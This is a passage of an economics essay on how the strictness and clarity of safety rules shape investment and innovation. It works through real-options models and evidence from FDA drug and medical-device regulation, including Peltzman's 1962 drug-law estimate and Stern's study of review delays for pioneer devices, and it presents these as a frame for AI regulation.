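# How clear and how strict safety rules are, and what that does to investment and innovation in AI

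## How strictness and uncertainty can each change a firm's decision to invest

Governments use safety regulation to keep dangerous products off the market or make sellers control the danger. In some industries, a firm may sell a product first and be held responsible for any harm afterwards, while in others, such as medicines and many medical devices, it must satisfy an outside examiner before selling. Complying with either kind of rule takes money and time, and economists have argued for decades over whether the rules also discourage firms from developing new products. The same debate now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), where the European Union has passed a general AI Act and several governments are deciding what to require of the developers of the most capable models.

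Regulation has at least two properties that can vary separately, though people on both sides of the debate tend to treat it as a single quantity. Stringency is how much a rule requires of a firm in tests, evidence, safeguards and cost. Clarity is how well the firm can foresee what the rule will require, how long compliance will take and how officials will enforce it. A posted limit of 20 kilometres an hour is strict and clear. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is unclear, because drivers cannot tell how strict it is until the police enforce it.

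### Four kinds of rule in medical devices

A rule can therefore be clear and lenient, clear and strict, unclear and lenient, or unclear and strict. Medical devices supply an example of each. Since 1976, US law has sorted devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple devices such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages, most of which a firm can sell without any review. Class II covers devices of moderate risk, such as infusion pumps. These usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which the firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, most often with laboratory tests and no clinical trial. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, such as heart valves. These normally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the firm must produce clinical evidence that the device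 is safe and effective. A device with no predecessor goes into class III by default, whatever its risk, but the FDA can move it to a lower class through a route called De Novo if its risk is low or moderate.

A company that makes a new blood-pressure cuff faces a clear and lenient rule. A company that makes a heart valve, in a category where the FDA has already approved several, faces a clear and strict one. The trials are expensive, but earlier approvals show roughly how many patients and how many years of follow-up the agency accepts. The first product in a new high-risk category falls under the same statute, but the standard is unclear because even the reviewers may not yet know what evidence will be enough. Ariel Stern's study of US device approvals found that these pioneers spend longer in review than follow-on products. Rules can be unclear and lenient for products that the law may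 or may not cover, as they were for many health apps before the FDA explained which software it meant to regulate as a device.

The EU has no central agency that approves medical devices as the FDA does. European law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and for nearly all devices above class I the maker hires a notified body, a private or semi-public organisation that a national government has appointed to certify products. With the certificate, the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. Under the directives of the 1990s, a maker had to show that a device was safe and performed as intended, which often took less clinical evidence than the FDA's premarket approval (PMA). Matthew Grennan and Robert Town based their model of the coronary stent market on that difference. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, which has applied since 2021, raised the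 requirements.

Safety rules can affect a firm's investment, its innovation and its choice of where to launch first in different ways. Investment is the money a firm commits to a project, and innovation is the new knowledge or product that results. The country where a firm first sells a product need not be the one where it does its research. For example, a company in Minnesota can design a medical device at home and sell it first in Germany. A stricter rule may raise spending, because trials are expensive, while reducing the number of new products that reach patients. People who say regulation "hurts innovation" may mean any of these effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

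### Why a firm may wait for an unclear rule

The textbook rule is to invest when the present value of the returns exceeds the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used an imaginary factory to show why this rule is unreliable when a firm cannot get its money back and can delay the decision. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building today has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has risen, has a net present value of $386. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. The right to build is an option, much like an option to buy a share, and the firm uses it up by building.

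In Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), investors weigh the extra return from committing early against the information they gain by waiting. The 1980 working-paper version gives a rule of thumb that investing now makes sense only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability of learning next period that the commitment was a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later gave the theory its standard treatment in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

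In this example, a safety rule takes the place of the widget price. A project costs 100 and returns 140, both as present values on the day the firm builds. Compliance will cost either 10 or 50, with equal odds, and the regulator will decide which in a year. The discount rate is 10%.

If the firm builds now, it expects to pay 30 for compliance and gain 140 − 100 − 30 = 10. If the cost turns out to be 50, the firm will still pay it, because the 100 is already spent and finishing brings in 140, but it will lose 10 overall. If the firm waits, it builds only when the cost is 10, for a gain of 30. The chance of this is one half, so the expected gain from waiting, discounted by a year, is 13.6, which is more than the 10 from building now.

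Bernanke's rule of thumb exactly accounts for the 3.6 by which waiting beats building. Waiting a year costs the firm 0.9, the discount on the 10 it would have gained by building now. But waiting also gives the firm a one-in-two chance of avoiding a loss of 10. That chance is worth 4.5 today, which is 3.6 more than the delay costs.

The same project under other rules behaves quite differently:

| Rule | Compliance cost | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year | What the firm does |
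|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, lenient | 10 for certain | 30 | 27.3 | Builds at once |
| Unclear, lenient | 0 or 20 | 30 | 27.3 | Builds at once |
| Unclear, strict | 10 or 50 | 10 | 13.6 | Waits, then builds if the cost is 10 |
| Clear, strict | 35 for certain | 5 | 4.5 | Builds at once |
| Clear, stricter still | 45 for certain | −5 | 0 | Never builds |

In the lenient rows, uncertainty gives the firm no reason to wait, because the project is worth building at either possible cost. Clarity affects when the firm invests only if the rule might turn out strict enough to make the firm regret having built. In this example, with the low cost held at 10, the firm prefers to wait only once the high cost passes about 43.

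A rule with a certain cost of 35 is more expensive on average than a vague rule that could cost either 10 or 50, which averages 30. But under the certain rule the firm always builds the project, and does so a year earlier, while under the vague rule it builds only half the time. This is the whole theoretical case for clear but demanding rules. The last row shows its limit. At a certain cost of 45, the firm never invests, while under the vague rule it sometimes would.

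The firm's owners, however, are better off with the unclear rule, which makes their project worth 13.6, than with a clear rule that costs 35, which makes it worth 5. Although the uncertainty leads them to invest later or not at all, they keep the good outcome and can walk away from the bad one. A clear rule that costs less than 40 gets the project built at once, but one that costs more than about 26 leaves the owners worse off than the uncertainty does. If the cost is between those two figures, a sensible firm will lobby against a rule under which it would build immediately. A firm's lobbying and its share price are therefore weak evidence about what would make it invest. Pindyck found the same split between value and investment in a model of factory capacity, where a firm that faces more volatile demand should hold less capital yet has a higher market value.

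One thing that can reduce the value of waiting is a long delay before the rule becomes clear. If the regulator needs four years to settle the compliance cost, waiting is worth 10.2 and the firm still narrowly prefers it. At five years the value falls to 9.3 and the firm builds now. Bernanke made the general point that uncertainty nobody expects to shrink soon does not affect the decision. Stokey (2016), in *Wait and see investment options under policy uncertainty*, similarly found that uncertainty about a pending tax change necessarily delays investment, even when the date of the change is random, as long as the change is likely enough to come soon. A permanently vague rule may therefore hold back less investment than a rule that officials promise for next year, and the delay would be worst if they repeated that promise every year.

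Competition also weakens the case for waiting. Pindyck noted that a firm has little reason to hold back when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one, or when a patent is running out. If a year's delay reduced the project's returns of 140 by 8, the advantage of waiting would be gone. A start-up with nine months of money left cannot wait a year, so unlike an established company, it does not really have the option worth 13.6 in the table.

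Finally, waiting helps only if the uncertainty will clear up without the firm investing. In separate work on projects of uncertain cost, Pindyck distinguished price changes outside the firm's control from difficulties that a firm discovers only by going ahead, and found that the two affect the decision very differently. His example was the construction of nuclear power plants in the 1980s. Some uncertainty about regulators is of the second kind, since a firm learns what reviewers want by submitting an application, and this gives it a reason to start, preferably on a small scale.

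### How a strict rule can help

The rule in the example only takes money away, but a strict rule can also add to a project's returns. The best-known argument for this comes from environmental policy. Michael Porter, a business strategist at Harvard, held that regulatory pressure makes firms find improvements they would otherwise miss. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, pointed out that firms fail to make profitable changes because managers have limited attention and organisations have inertia. A firm can meet a lax rule by adding a filter to the end of a pipe, but a strict rule forces it to redesign the process, which may save more than the firm spends on compliance.

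Porter and van der Linde supported their argument with individual cases. The electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with ozone-depleting chemicals. Its scientists first thought this impossible, then found a reusable cleaning agent that improved average quality and lowered costs. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker that faced closure for breaking its discharge permit, spent $220,000 on a system that recycled all its plating water, instead of about $500,000 on a treatment plant that would only have met the permit. The system then saved it more than $115,000 a year. A dye plant in New Jersey raised its yield by 40% through changes prompted by new standards, though a footnote adds that the plant later closed. Porter and van der Linde admitted that nobody had tabulated such cases broadly, and success stories cannot show how often strict rules simply cost firms money.

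Economists immediately objected that a profit-seeking firm wouldn't need a law to make it take available savings. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) collects the possible answers. A manager may put off a change that costs money now and brings benefits later. Or firms may spend too little on research because rivals would copy the results, in which case a rule that binds them all can leave them all better off. The paper also distinguishes three versions of the Porter hypothesis that people confuse. The weak version is that well-designed regulation prompts innovation. The strong version is that this innovation more than covers the cost of the regulation. The narrow version is that rules that set a required result but leave the method open prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe the method.

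The weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation increases innovation, has the most support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), a meta-analysis of 58 papers, found that environmental regulation generally raises green innovation, and it also supported the narrow version. The strong version, that regulation improves business performance, has less support. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation* cites a 2008 study by Lanoie and colleagues that tested both the weak and strong versions and found that regulation raised research spending but on balance lowered business performance. The effect also seems to depend on the economy. IMD's *The hidden rules of green innovation* (2026) reports that further environmental policy brings only marginal gains in advanced economies, where it can also shift attention to compliance, and has stronger effects in emerging ones.

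Much of this may not apply to product safety. Pollution is often wasted material that the firm has paid for, so a firm that pollutes less can save money directly. A device that injures patients doesn't waste material its maker has bought, so making it safer saves money only by avoiding lawsuits, recalls and damage to the firm's reputation.

The other benefit, which suits safety better, is that strict rules can help buyers tell good products from bad. A surgeon cannot see how often an implant will fail after five years, and a hospital cannot check it cheaply. When buyers cannot tell the difference, they will not pay extra for good products, and careful makers lose out. Ambec and colleagues describe this for environmental quality: under fierce competition only the dirty products survive, unless a credible label lets buyers identify the clean ones. A demanding approval process can do the same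 for medical devices. Suppose approval persuades enough buyers to raise the returns in the example from 140 to 150. The project that a known compliance cost of 45 had made unprofitable now gains 5. This works only if bad products fail the test, since a certificate that every product gets gives buyers no information. It also favours some firms over others, because makers of poor implants were profiting from buyers' inability to tell the difference.

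### What the evidence on policy uncertainty supports

In 1990 Pindyck called the gap between theory and measurement in this field disturbing. Much of the work since then uses an index that Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built to track uncertainty about US economic policy. Its largest component counts articles in ten newspapers that contain a word for uncertainty, a word for the economy and a policy term such as "Congress" or "White House". The rest comes from expiring tax provisions and disagreement among economic forecasters.

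Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, found a strong negative relation between this index and the capital spending of individual firms. According to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), they estimate that a doubling of the index is associated with a drop of about 8.7% in quarterly investment rates. The index nearly tripled during the 2008 financial crisis, and they attribute almost a third of the 32% drop in capital investment in that period to this increase. The effect grows for four or five quarters and can last for eight, after which firms catch up. It is stronger for firms whose investments are harder to reverse, as the theory of waiting predicts.

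A serious objection is that newspapers write about uncertain policy when the economy is doing badly, which is also when firms invest less. Karolyi's *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, an editorial in the journal that published Gulen and Ion, stressed how well their result stands up to controls for general economic uncertainty. But Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, split each of a dozen policy uncertainty indices into the part that past wages, prices, employment, output, consumer sentiment and GDP can predict, and the part left over. For most of the indices, the predictable part made up more than half of the variation, and it alone accounted for the link with investment. The leftover part still included the shocks it should, such as the dispute over the US debt ceiling, but in most tests it had no effect, and in a few the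 sign turned positive. They conclude that these indices cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty, not that uncertainty is harmless. The 8.7% is best read as a correlation that owes a good deal to ordinary recessions.

Elections give a cleaner test, because their dates don't depend on the economy. Jens (2017), in *Political uncertainty and investment*, found that firms' investment falls 5% before US elections for governor, and up to 15% among firms particularly exposed to politics. Whether it rebounds afterwards depends in part on whether the incumbent wins. Some of it may leave the state permanently, as manufacturers' investment did in work on close races for governor by Nathan Falk and Cameron Shelton, described in a research summary from the American Economic Association. Elections also meet the condition for waiting almost perfectly, since everybody knows when the uncertainty will end.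 They are therefore good evidence that firms wait, but weaker evidence of how firms respond to a rule that stays vague for ten years.

Studies disagree about how political uncertainty affects innovation. Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *What Affects Innovation More*, compared patents in 43 countries from 1976 to 2010. Patenting did not differ on average between left, centre and right governments, but it dropped in the year after a national election, and the most influential inventions dropped furthest. The study measures policy by a government's position on the left-right scale, which does not show how strict its safety rules are, so the results are not direct evidence that the clarity of rules matters more than their content. Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2024), in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, found that close elections for governor raise American firms' spending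 on research and development (R&D), most of all in high-tech and politically sensitive industries. They argue that early research gives a firm the option to expand later, and that this option is more valuable when the future is harder to predict. Both studies could be right if firms continue research but delay building factories, but the 43-country study also reports lower R&D spending, so they still disagree.

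The closest analogue to an approval queue is in China, where the government has at times suspended stock-market listings and left firms that already had permission to list waiting for an unknown period. Cong and Howell, in *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, found that these firms innovated less during the suspension and for years after they listed, though their tangible investment recovered. The suspension also delayed the money firms would have raised by listing, so uncertainty may not explain all of the decline in innovation.

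None of these studies separates the effect of a rule's clarity from the effect of its demands. *Return Dynamics of Reporting Regulation*, a study from the Ruhr University Bochum, tries to do so for EU rules on company reporting between 2000 and 2022, using share returns. On average, the rules neither raised nor lowered firm value. But the end of uncertainty about a rule raised firm value in the first quarter, more so where the uncertainty had been greater, and the gain then faded. Share prices also responded in the first quarter to the time allowed for implementation, which is easy to find in the text. They responded to changes in scope and content only in the second quarter, apparently because investors needed time to work out what the complicated text meant for a firm.

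That is good evidence that investors react to clarity and to content separately, and at different speeds. It is weaker evidence about firms' investment. A reporting rule costs money but will seldom stop a firm from selling its product, and that risk is what makes waiting worthwhile in the example. Share prices also reflect a firm's value, which in the example moves in the opposite direction from investment.

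### How researchers measure the effect of a rule

Researchers can rarely run an experiment on a safety law, so they look for a comparison to use instead. The most common method is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group that the rule affects and subtracts the change over the same years in a similar group that it does not affect. If launches of a regulated device fall from 50 a year to 40, and launches of an unregulated one fall from 50 to 47, the estimated effect is a loss of 7 launches a year. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the rule.

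*Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* studies two EU directives that all member states had to adopt but adopted at different times, so late adopters serve as a comparison for early ones. On average, trading became easier in countries as they tightened their rules. A single European rule can be stricter in some countries than in others, so the study also compares countries by how strictly they implemented and enforced the directives.

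When launches are counted by location, a difference-in-differences estimate counts a move twice if a firm shifts its launch between the group under the rule and the comparison group. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 20 launches a year, Europe tightens its law, and 5 of its launches move to the United States. Europe now has 15 and the United States 25, so the estimated loss is 10, twice Europe's true loss, even though the total across both is still 40.

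An event study measures how share prices respond to an announcement. The researcher predicts each firm's return over the surrounding days from the movement of the whole market, then subtracts the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. In the European Accounting Association's *Do investors value mandatory sustainability reporting standards?*, the average three-day abnormal return was 0.301% across four events in the making of the EU's sustainability reporting standards. The method is quick and needs no follow-up data, but it misses any effect that investors had already expected. It also doesn't show why a price rose. For example, a rule that shuts out new competitors can raise the share prices of established firms even if they develop no new products.

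The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the method. Patents are plentiful and go back decades, and later citations give some idea of their quality, which is why Bhattacharya and colleagues chose them. But firms keep many advances secret, software makers often do not patent, and a patent on a device that never reaches a patient counts the same as one on a device that does. Launch counts measure what people can buy, but they omit projects that firms dropped before making them public, count a trivial variant the same as a breakthrough, and fall in one country when a product has merely launched first in another. Funding responds fastest and is often the only figure available for young firms, but it changes with investors' moods as well as the law and omits research that large companies pay for out of their own revenue. R&D spending poses a problem particular to this subject because it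 includes clinical trials, so a stricter rule can raise spending while the number of new devices falls.

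## 1962 to 2007: US approval before sale and the penalty for being first

Between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, American drug companies raised their research spending severalfold, but by the end of that period they were introducing fewer than half as many new drugs as at the start. Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, and economists have argued since then about how much of the drop it caused.

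### The 1962 drug law and Peltzman's estimate

Before 1962 a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. Senator Estes Kefauver, who opened hearings on the industry in 1959, wanted to add another test. His complaint was mostly about money. He argued that companies patented small variations on existing drugs, exaggerated what they could do, and charged more than they were worth. His proposal probably would not have become law without the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing rules, but some American doctors had received it for trials.

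The 1962 amendments required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's review and gave the agency power over trials in people. A company had to file its trial plan in advance, and the FDA could stop the trial or order changes at any point. The law therefore made the rules both stricter and less clear, because firms had to supply more evidence and no longer had a date by which they would get an answer.

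Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many drugs the law had kept off the market. He counted new chemical entities, drugs made of a single compound that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of these a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman modeled the years before it. In his model, companies want a stock of drug formulas that grows with the size of the market, which they judge from recent prescriptions and spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have, about two-thirds of it based on data from 1948 to 1962. The model tracked most of the ups and downs in those years, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law. For the years after 1962, it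 predicted 41 new drugs a year, but the actual figure was about 16. Peltzman blamed the law for the whole difference.

Fifteen annual figures are few for such a model, but Peltzman got a similar result from a second version, fitted to differences between 42 types of drug in 1960–62. It predicted that introductions would be about 106% of their level in those years, but they fell to 43%. Research costs per new drug had already been rising by nearly 15% a year, and they were about twice what that trend implied. He estimated the extra delay before a drug earned anything at two years or more.

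Fewer new drugs would be good news if the missing ones were those Kefauver had complained about. Peltzman looked for signs of this among expert buyers and found little. Hospitals were slower than other buyers to adopt drugs introduced in 1960–62, but they did not reject them. One year after launch, these drugs had 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories and 14% of sales outside hospitals. By the fourth year, the hospital share had doubled to 11.8%, close to the share elsewhere. The committees that chose which drugs Illinois and California would pay for were no more likely to list drugs the FDA had approved under the new law than older ones.

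The best evidence in the law's favour came from the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. Peltzman read them deliberately harshly and counted 16 of the 80 drugs they covered from 1960–62 as doubtful, and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The share fell from 20% to about 10%, and chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in fifteen. He estimated the waste on these drugs at $17.3 million a year before the law and $3.4 million after it. But the waste had hardly changed as a share of the benefit that patients got from new drugs, and he concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well. Overall, he estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

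That estimate leaves out safety, which he treated in separate work, so it doesn't count any harm that the stricter trials prevented. A fall in the number of new products also doesn't necessarily harm patients. *Peltzman Revisited* found that easing the rules for makers of generic drugs around 2017 discouraged innovation, but that consumers gained more from the added competition than they lost.

### Other causes of the drop

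In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had attributed to the law everything his model could not explain. They collected other explanations, two of which came from the FDA.

The FDA first argued that the drop was an illusion, because the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. But most academic lists of important drugs show a decline, as does at least one of the FDA's own. Sales figures do too. Drugs launched in 1957–61 had 20% of the prescription market at the end of 1961, while drugs launched in 1967–71 had 5.5% at the end of 1971. The number of launches fell from 233 to 76 between those periods, so market share fell slightly faster than launches. Market share would have fallen much more slowly if companies had dropped only trivial products.

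Later the FDA accepted that the drop was real and blamed the state of the science. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told Congress that the discoveries of the previous generation had left fewer gaps to fill, and that approvals were also declining in England, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott blamed thalidomide itself. After such a catastrophe, he argued, doctors would prescribe new drugs less readily and companies would risk less on them, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Dr. Pettinga of the drug company Eli Lilly pointed out that tests for poisoning and birth defects had become more elaborate and expensive. Firms would have adopted them without any law, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

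Fewer discoveries left to make, fear of new drugs and more expensive laboratory tests would all have affected Britain too, where thalidomide had actually been on sale. Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as their control, since its drug companies resembled American ones but were regulated very differently. Peltzman had already made a rough version of this comparison, in which the United States had 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 in 1966–71. If the ratio would have stayed the same without the law, the United States lost 54% of the new drugs it would otherwise have had. Peltzman's model put the loss for the same years at 66%.

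The British comparison deserves more weight because it allows for causes that the model ignores. It still suggests that the law was mostly to blame, but it could be wrong in either direction. Most new British drugs came from firms with large American sales. If the American law led such a firm to abandon a drug altogether, Britain lost it too, and the comparison understates the damage. If the firm launched the drug in Britain instead of the United States, the comparison counts the loss twice.

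Neither method shows which part of the law did the harm. Requiring expensive proof that a drug works made the law stricter, while the lack of a deadline and the FDA's power to change a trial midway made it less clear. Either could have made drug development riskier, and the share of drugs that failed after entering clinical trials rose from about two in three in the 1950s to more than nine in ten by the 1970s.

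### Approval for devices and deadlines for drugs

Policymakers were extremely unreceptive to studies of this kind, according to an essay in the Cato Institute's archive. In 1976, three years after Peltzman's article, several widely reported device failures prompted Congress to extend approval before sale to medical devices, which the states had until then regulated as they saw fit. The riskiest devices now had to go through premarket approval (PMA). They are about 1% of the devices the FDA handles in a year, but they include the most expensive. In 2008 Americans spent about $13 billion on six kinds of implant, roughly a tenth of all spending on devices.

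Congress brought back a kind of deadline for drug reviews in 1992, thirty years after abolishing the old one. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the agency commits to speed targets in return. By 1997 it was to act on 90% of standard applications within twelve months and 90% of priority applications within six. The targets make the length of the wait clearer without changing what a company has to prove. A company still can't be sure when it will get a final decision, because the agency can meet a target by sending an application back with questions. Device makers had no such arrangement until 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*.

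### The first device of its kind

Peltzman and his critics counted drugs per year, while Ariel Stern studied individual applications, which let her ask which firms wait longest and why. She described her data and tests in her Harvard dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), and published the main results as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017).

Stern's data cover 847 high-risk devices that the FDA approved, all from applications filed between 1977 and 2007. The FDA files each device under a product code, a narrow category whose devices are usually good substitutes for one another, such as drug-eluting stents or silicone breast implants. The 847 devices fall under 249 codes. Approval took an average of 18.1 months from the date of application.

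Within each code she ranked the devices by date of application and called the first one the pioneer. She compared it with the first device in the same code whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the pioneer. She did not simply use the second device, because its maker could have applied while the FDA was still examining the pioneer, when reviewers had no finished case to go by. She adjusted for the year, the medical specialty, the firm's earlier approvals and whether the device had priority.

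Pioneers spent 34% longer in review, or 7.2 extra months. The 34% is a coefficient from a logarithmic model, which Stern read directly as a percentage; the exact conversion gives about 40%. Only the first device in a code had this delay. The second took about as long as later ones, and once Stern left the pioneers out, a device's place in the order no longer predicted its time in review.

Drugs showed the opposite pattern. In the same tests on 693 drugs in 187 disease groups, reviews took about 2% longer for each later place in the order of entry. The first drug in a group took 19.3 months on average, compared with 23.5 months for all drugs. The first device in a code took 21.5 months, compared with 18.1 for all devices. Deadlines for drug reviews can't explain this contrast, because Stern compared early drugs with later drugs and early devices with later devices, and allowed for changes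 over time.

In her account, regulators prefer to be quick with the first product of a kind, but they need extra time when they don't know how to judge it. For drugs, the preference for speed outweighs the need for extra time, because the FDA has had decades to settle what an application contains. Nearly all drugs go through the same phases of controlled trials, and patients take them in a handful of ways. Devices vary much more. Surgeons implant them by hundreds of different methods, and the regulations accept several kinds of trial, so long as qualified experts could fairly conclude from the evidence that the device is safe and effective. That standard is broad enough for both pacemakers and breast implants, but it doesn't specify how many patients the maker of a new device should enrol. In 2002 the company Acorn Cardiovascular believed that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was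 close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

Stern estimated that the typical delay of 7.2 months costs a firm at least $6.7 million, or more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. She applied a discount rate of 11.5% a year to that total, which averaged about $94 million in a survey. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the firm has spent all $94 million before it applies and ignores what the firm pays its staff while it waits.

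She also estimated that the 7.2-month delay costs a device about 8% of its lifetime revenue. Medtronic, the largest device company, earned 38% of its 2013 revenue from products less than three years old, and the delay is a fifth of three years, which gives about 8%. But a company's share of revenue from recent products is different from the share of lifetime revenue that one product earns in its first three years. A late launch may also postpone some sales without losing them.

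In return for the delay, the pioneer has the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices, before the FDA approves a second product. The delay equals between 16% and 21% of that period, so being first may still be profitable. But the pioneer cannot charge later applicants for what they learn from its application, which gives a firm a reason to let a rival go first.

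Some of the FDA's outside advisers may understand this. In another chapter of the dissertation, Stern examined votes by expert advisory committees at 110 meetings. Members with financial ties to industry were 18% more likely than others to vote for a new device. The pattern came from members with ties to the applicant's competitors, not to the applicant itself. Stern suggests that approving the first product makes it easier for a competitor to get its own approved later. But members with industry ties might just be more enthusiastic about new technology, and her sample was too small to tell which explanation is right.

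### Novel technology or an unwritten standard

A pioneer might wait longer because the reviewers don't understand its technology, or because nobody has settled what its application should contain. Publishing criteria would help much more with the second problem than the first. Stern separated the two explanations using cases where the FDA gave a new product code to a familiar kind of device.

The FDA approved the first implantable cardioverter defibrillator, which uses electrical pulses to correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer models under their own codes, in one case because the device had two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first device under such a code counts as a pioneer in the FDA's files, even though reviewers have known the technology for years. Stern sorted heart devices into eight families, including pacemakers, stents and replacement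 valves, covering 36 codes. She then separately estimated the effects of being first in a code and first in a whole family.

Being first in a code added 5.3 to 7.2 months to review, even after she allowed for being first in the family, which had no detectable effect of its own. She concluded that technological novelty is largely unrelated to time in review, but that is too strong for the data. The eight families can have only eight first devices, and the estimate for those devices is compatible with anything from a review 12 months shorter to one 10 months longer. A new code may also mark a real technical difference, since the FDA created these codes when designs changed. Her finding that familiar technology didn't spare a device the delay is better supported. Aaron Chatterji's work on venture-backed device companies gives it some support, since familiarity with the FDA's procedures predicted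 their success better than technical knowledge did.

Stern's evidence on the other source of delay comes from guidance, the documents in which the FDA tells firms what tests and evidence it expects for a type of product. She found four that set criteria for high-risk heart devices, covering nine product codes. Review times were shorter after each one:

| Device type | Guidance published | Average months in review before | Average months in review after |
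|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 |

These averages come from 49 applications before the guidance and only 15 after it. The FDA may also have chosen to write guidance for popular devices whose reviews were going to speed up anyway. Stern therefore compared each device with two heart devices from codes that never received guidance, matched on year of application, order of entry and the code's average review time. Her most cautious estimate is that guidance shortened review by 6.1 months, or 41%.

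All four guidance documents appeared after 2007. She ended her main sample in that year because only the quickest of the later applications would have been approved by the time she collected the data. Her data on applications that followed the guidance therefore probably leave out some slow reviews, a problem she doesn't discuss. Matching by year of application corrects for part of this, because the comparison devices are missing slow reviews too. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the averages in the table suggest, but 15 applications are too few to show by how much.

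The guidance result shows that written criteria speed up review in an established category, but not that they would have spared pioneers the penalty. The penalty disappears with the first device that applies after the pioneer's approval, usually without any guidance, so the FDA and the industry seem to learn most of what they need from one finished review. The guidance came much later and shortened reviews further for firms that were already following others.

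The FDA may not have been able to publish criteria in time for the pioneer. It received the first application for a drug-eluting stent in 2002 and published its criteria in 2008, after it had received five applications and approved four. Some of those six years may be ordinary regulatory lag, which the FDA could have cut. But reviewers spent some of that time learning what to ask for, and criteria written in 2002 would have been vague or wrong. Stern suggests that the FDA publish criteria earlier where it can, and that firms with new kinds of device work with the agency on the standard long before they apply.

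Shorter reviews also don't show whether the standard itself changed. The devices still needed premarket approval, so the rule stayed strict in law. But clear criteria may have led firms to do more testing before applying, which would move part of the delay to a period that the study doesn't measure. Or the criteria may have required less evidence than reviewers used to request. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of adverse events. This is a correlation, and doctors may use the devices that pass quickly in more patients, but it is a reason not to treat every shorter review as an improvement.

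### Which firms go first

If delay is expensive, it should deter the firms that can least afford it, such as start-ups. Stern tested this on makers of heart devices. She called a firm financially constrained if it was not listed on a stock exchange, had annual revenue of no more than $500 million and was not a subsidiary of a larger company.

Such firms made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers, but the size of the gap depends on when she classified them. Based on their status a year before applying, they were 17.2% of pioneers and 23.0% of followers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The shares were 10.3% and 19.4% when she excluded firms that belonged to, or soon joined, an established company, and 6.9% and 14.3% when she excluded every firm that was ever part of one. In each of these last two cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7%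 of the time.

The larger gaps may be overstated because the stricter definitions of a small firm use information from after the application. A big company is more likely to buy a small firm whose device is the first of its kind. If that happens often, the stricter definitions exclude successful small pioneers and make small firms look less likely to pioneer than they were. The first definition avoids this problem, but it gives the weakest result. The evidence therefore fits the idea that delay discourages small pioneers but supports it only weakly.

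A more basic limit, which Stern acknowledges, is that the data include only devices the FDA approved. The FDA rejects almost no devices after a full review, but many firms may get permission to test a device in patients and then never apply for approval. The data therefore omit start-ups that ran out of money during the trial and investors who looked at the likely wait and funded something else. The study measures how long successful applicants spent in review and the order in which they entered the market, but not how much anyone invested or how many projects were never started.

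The nearest evidence on this is a study of nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles to treat disease. In 2007 the FDA released a report on how it would regulate the field. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process* used the report to study regulatory uncertainty, and found that the uncertainty slowed the move from scientific research to technical applications. This happened only for research on emerging topics, apparently because companies held back. Companies thus seem to have been most cautious where the FDA had the least experience, as Stern's results would suggest.

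Neither study can show what a firm would have done under an equally clear but less strict rule, because premarket approval stayed in force throughout the reviews Stern examined. The FDA did move some older devices to less strict rules once it knew their risks.

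## 1980 to 2015: What happened when the US moved proven devices to lighter rules

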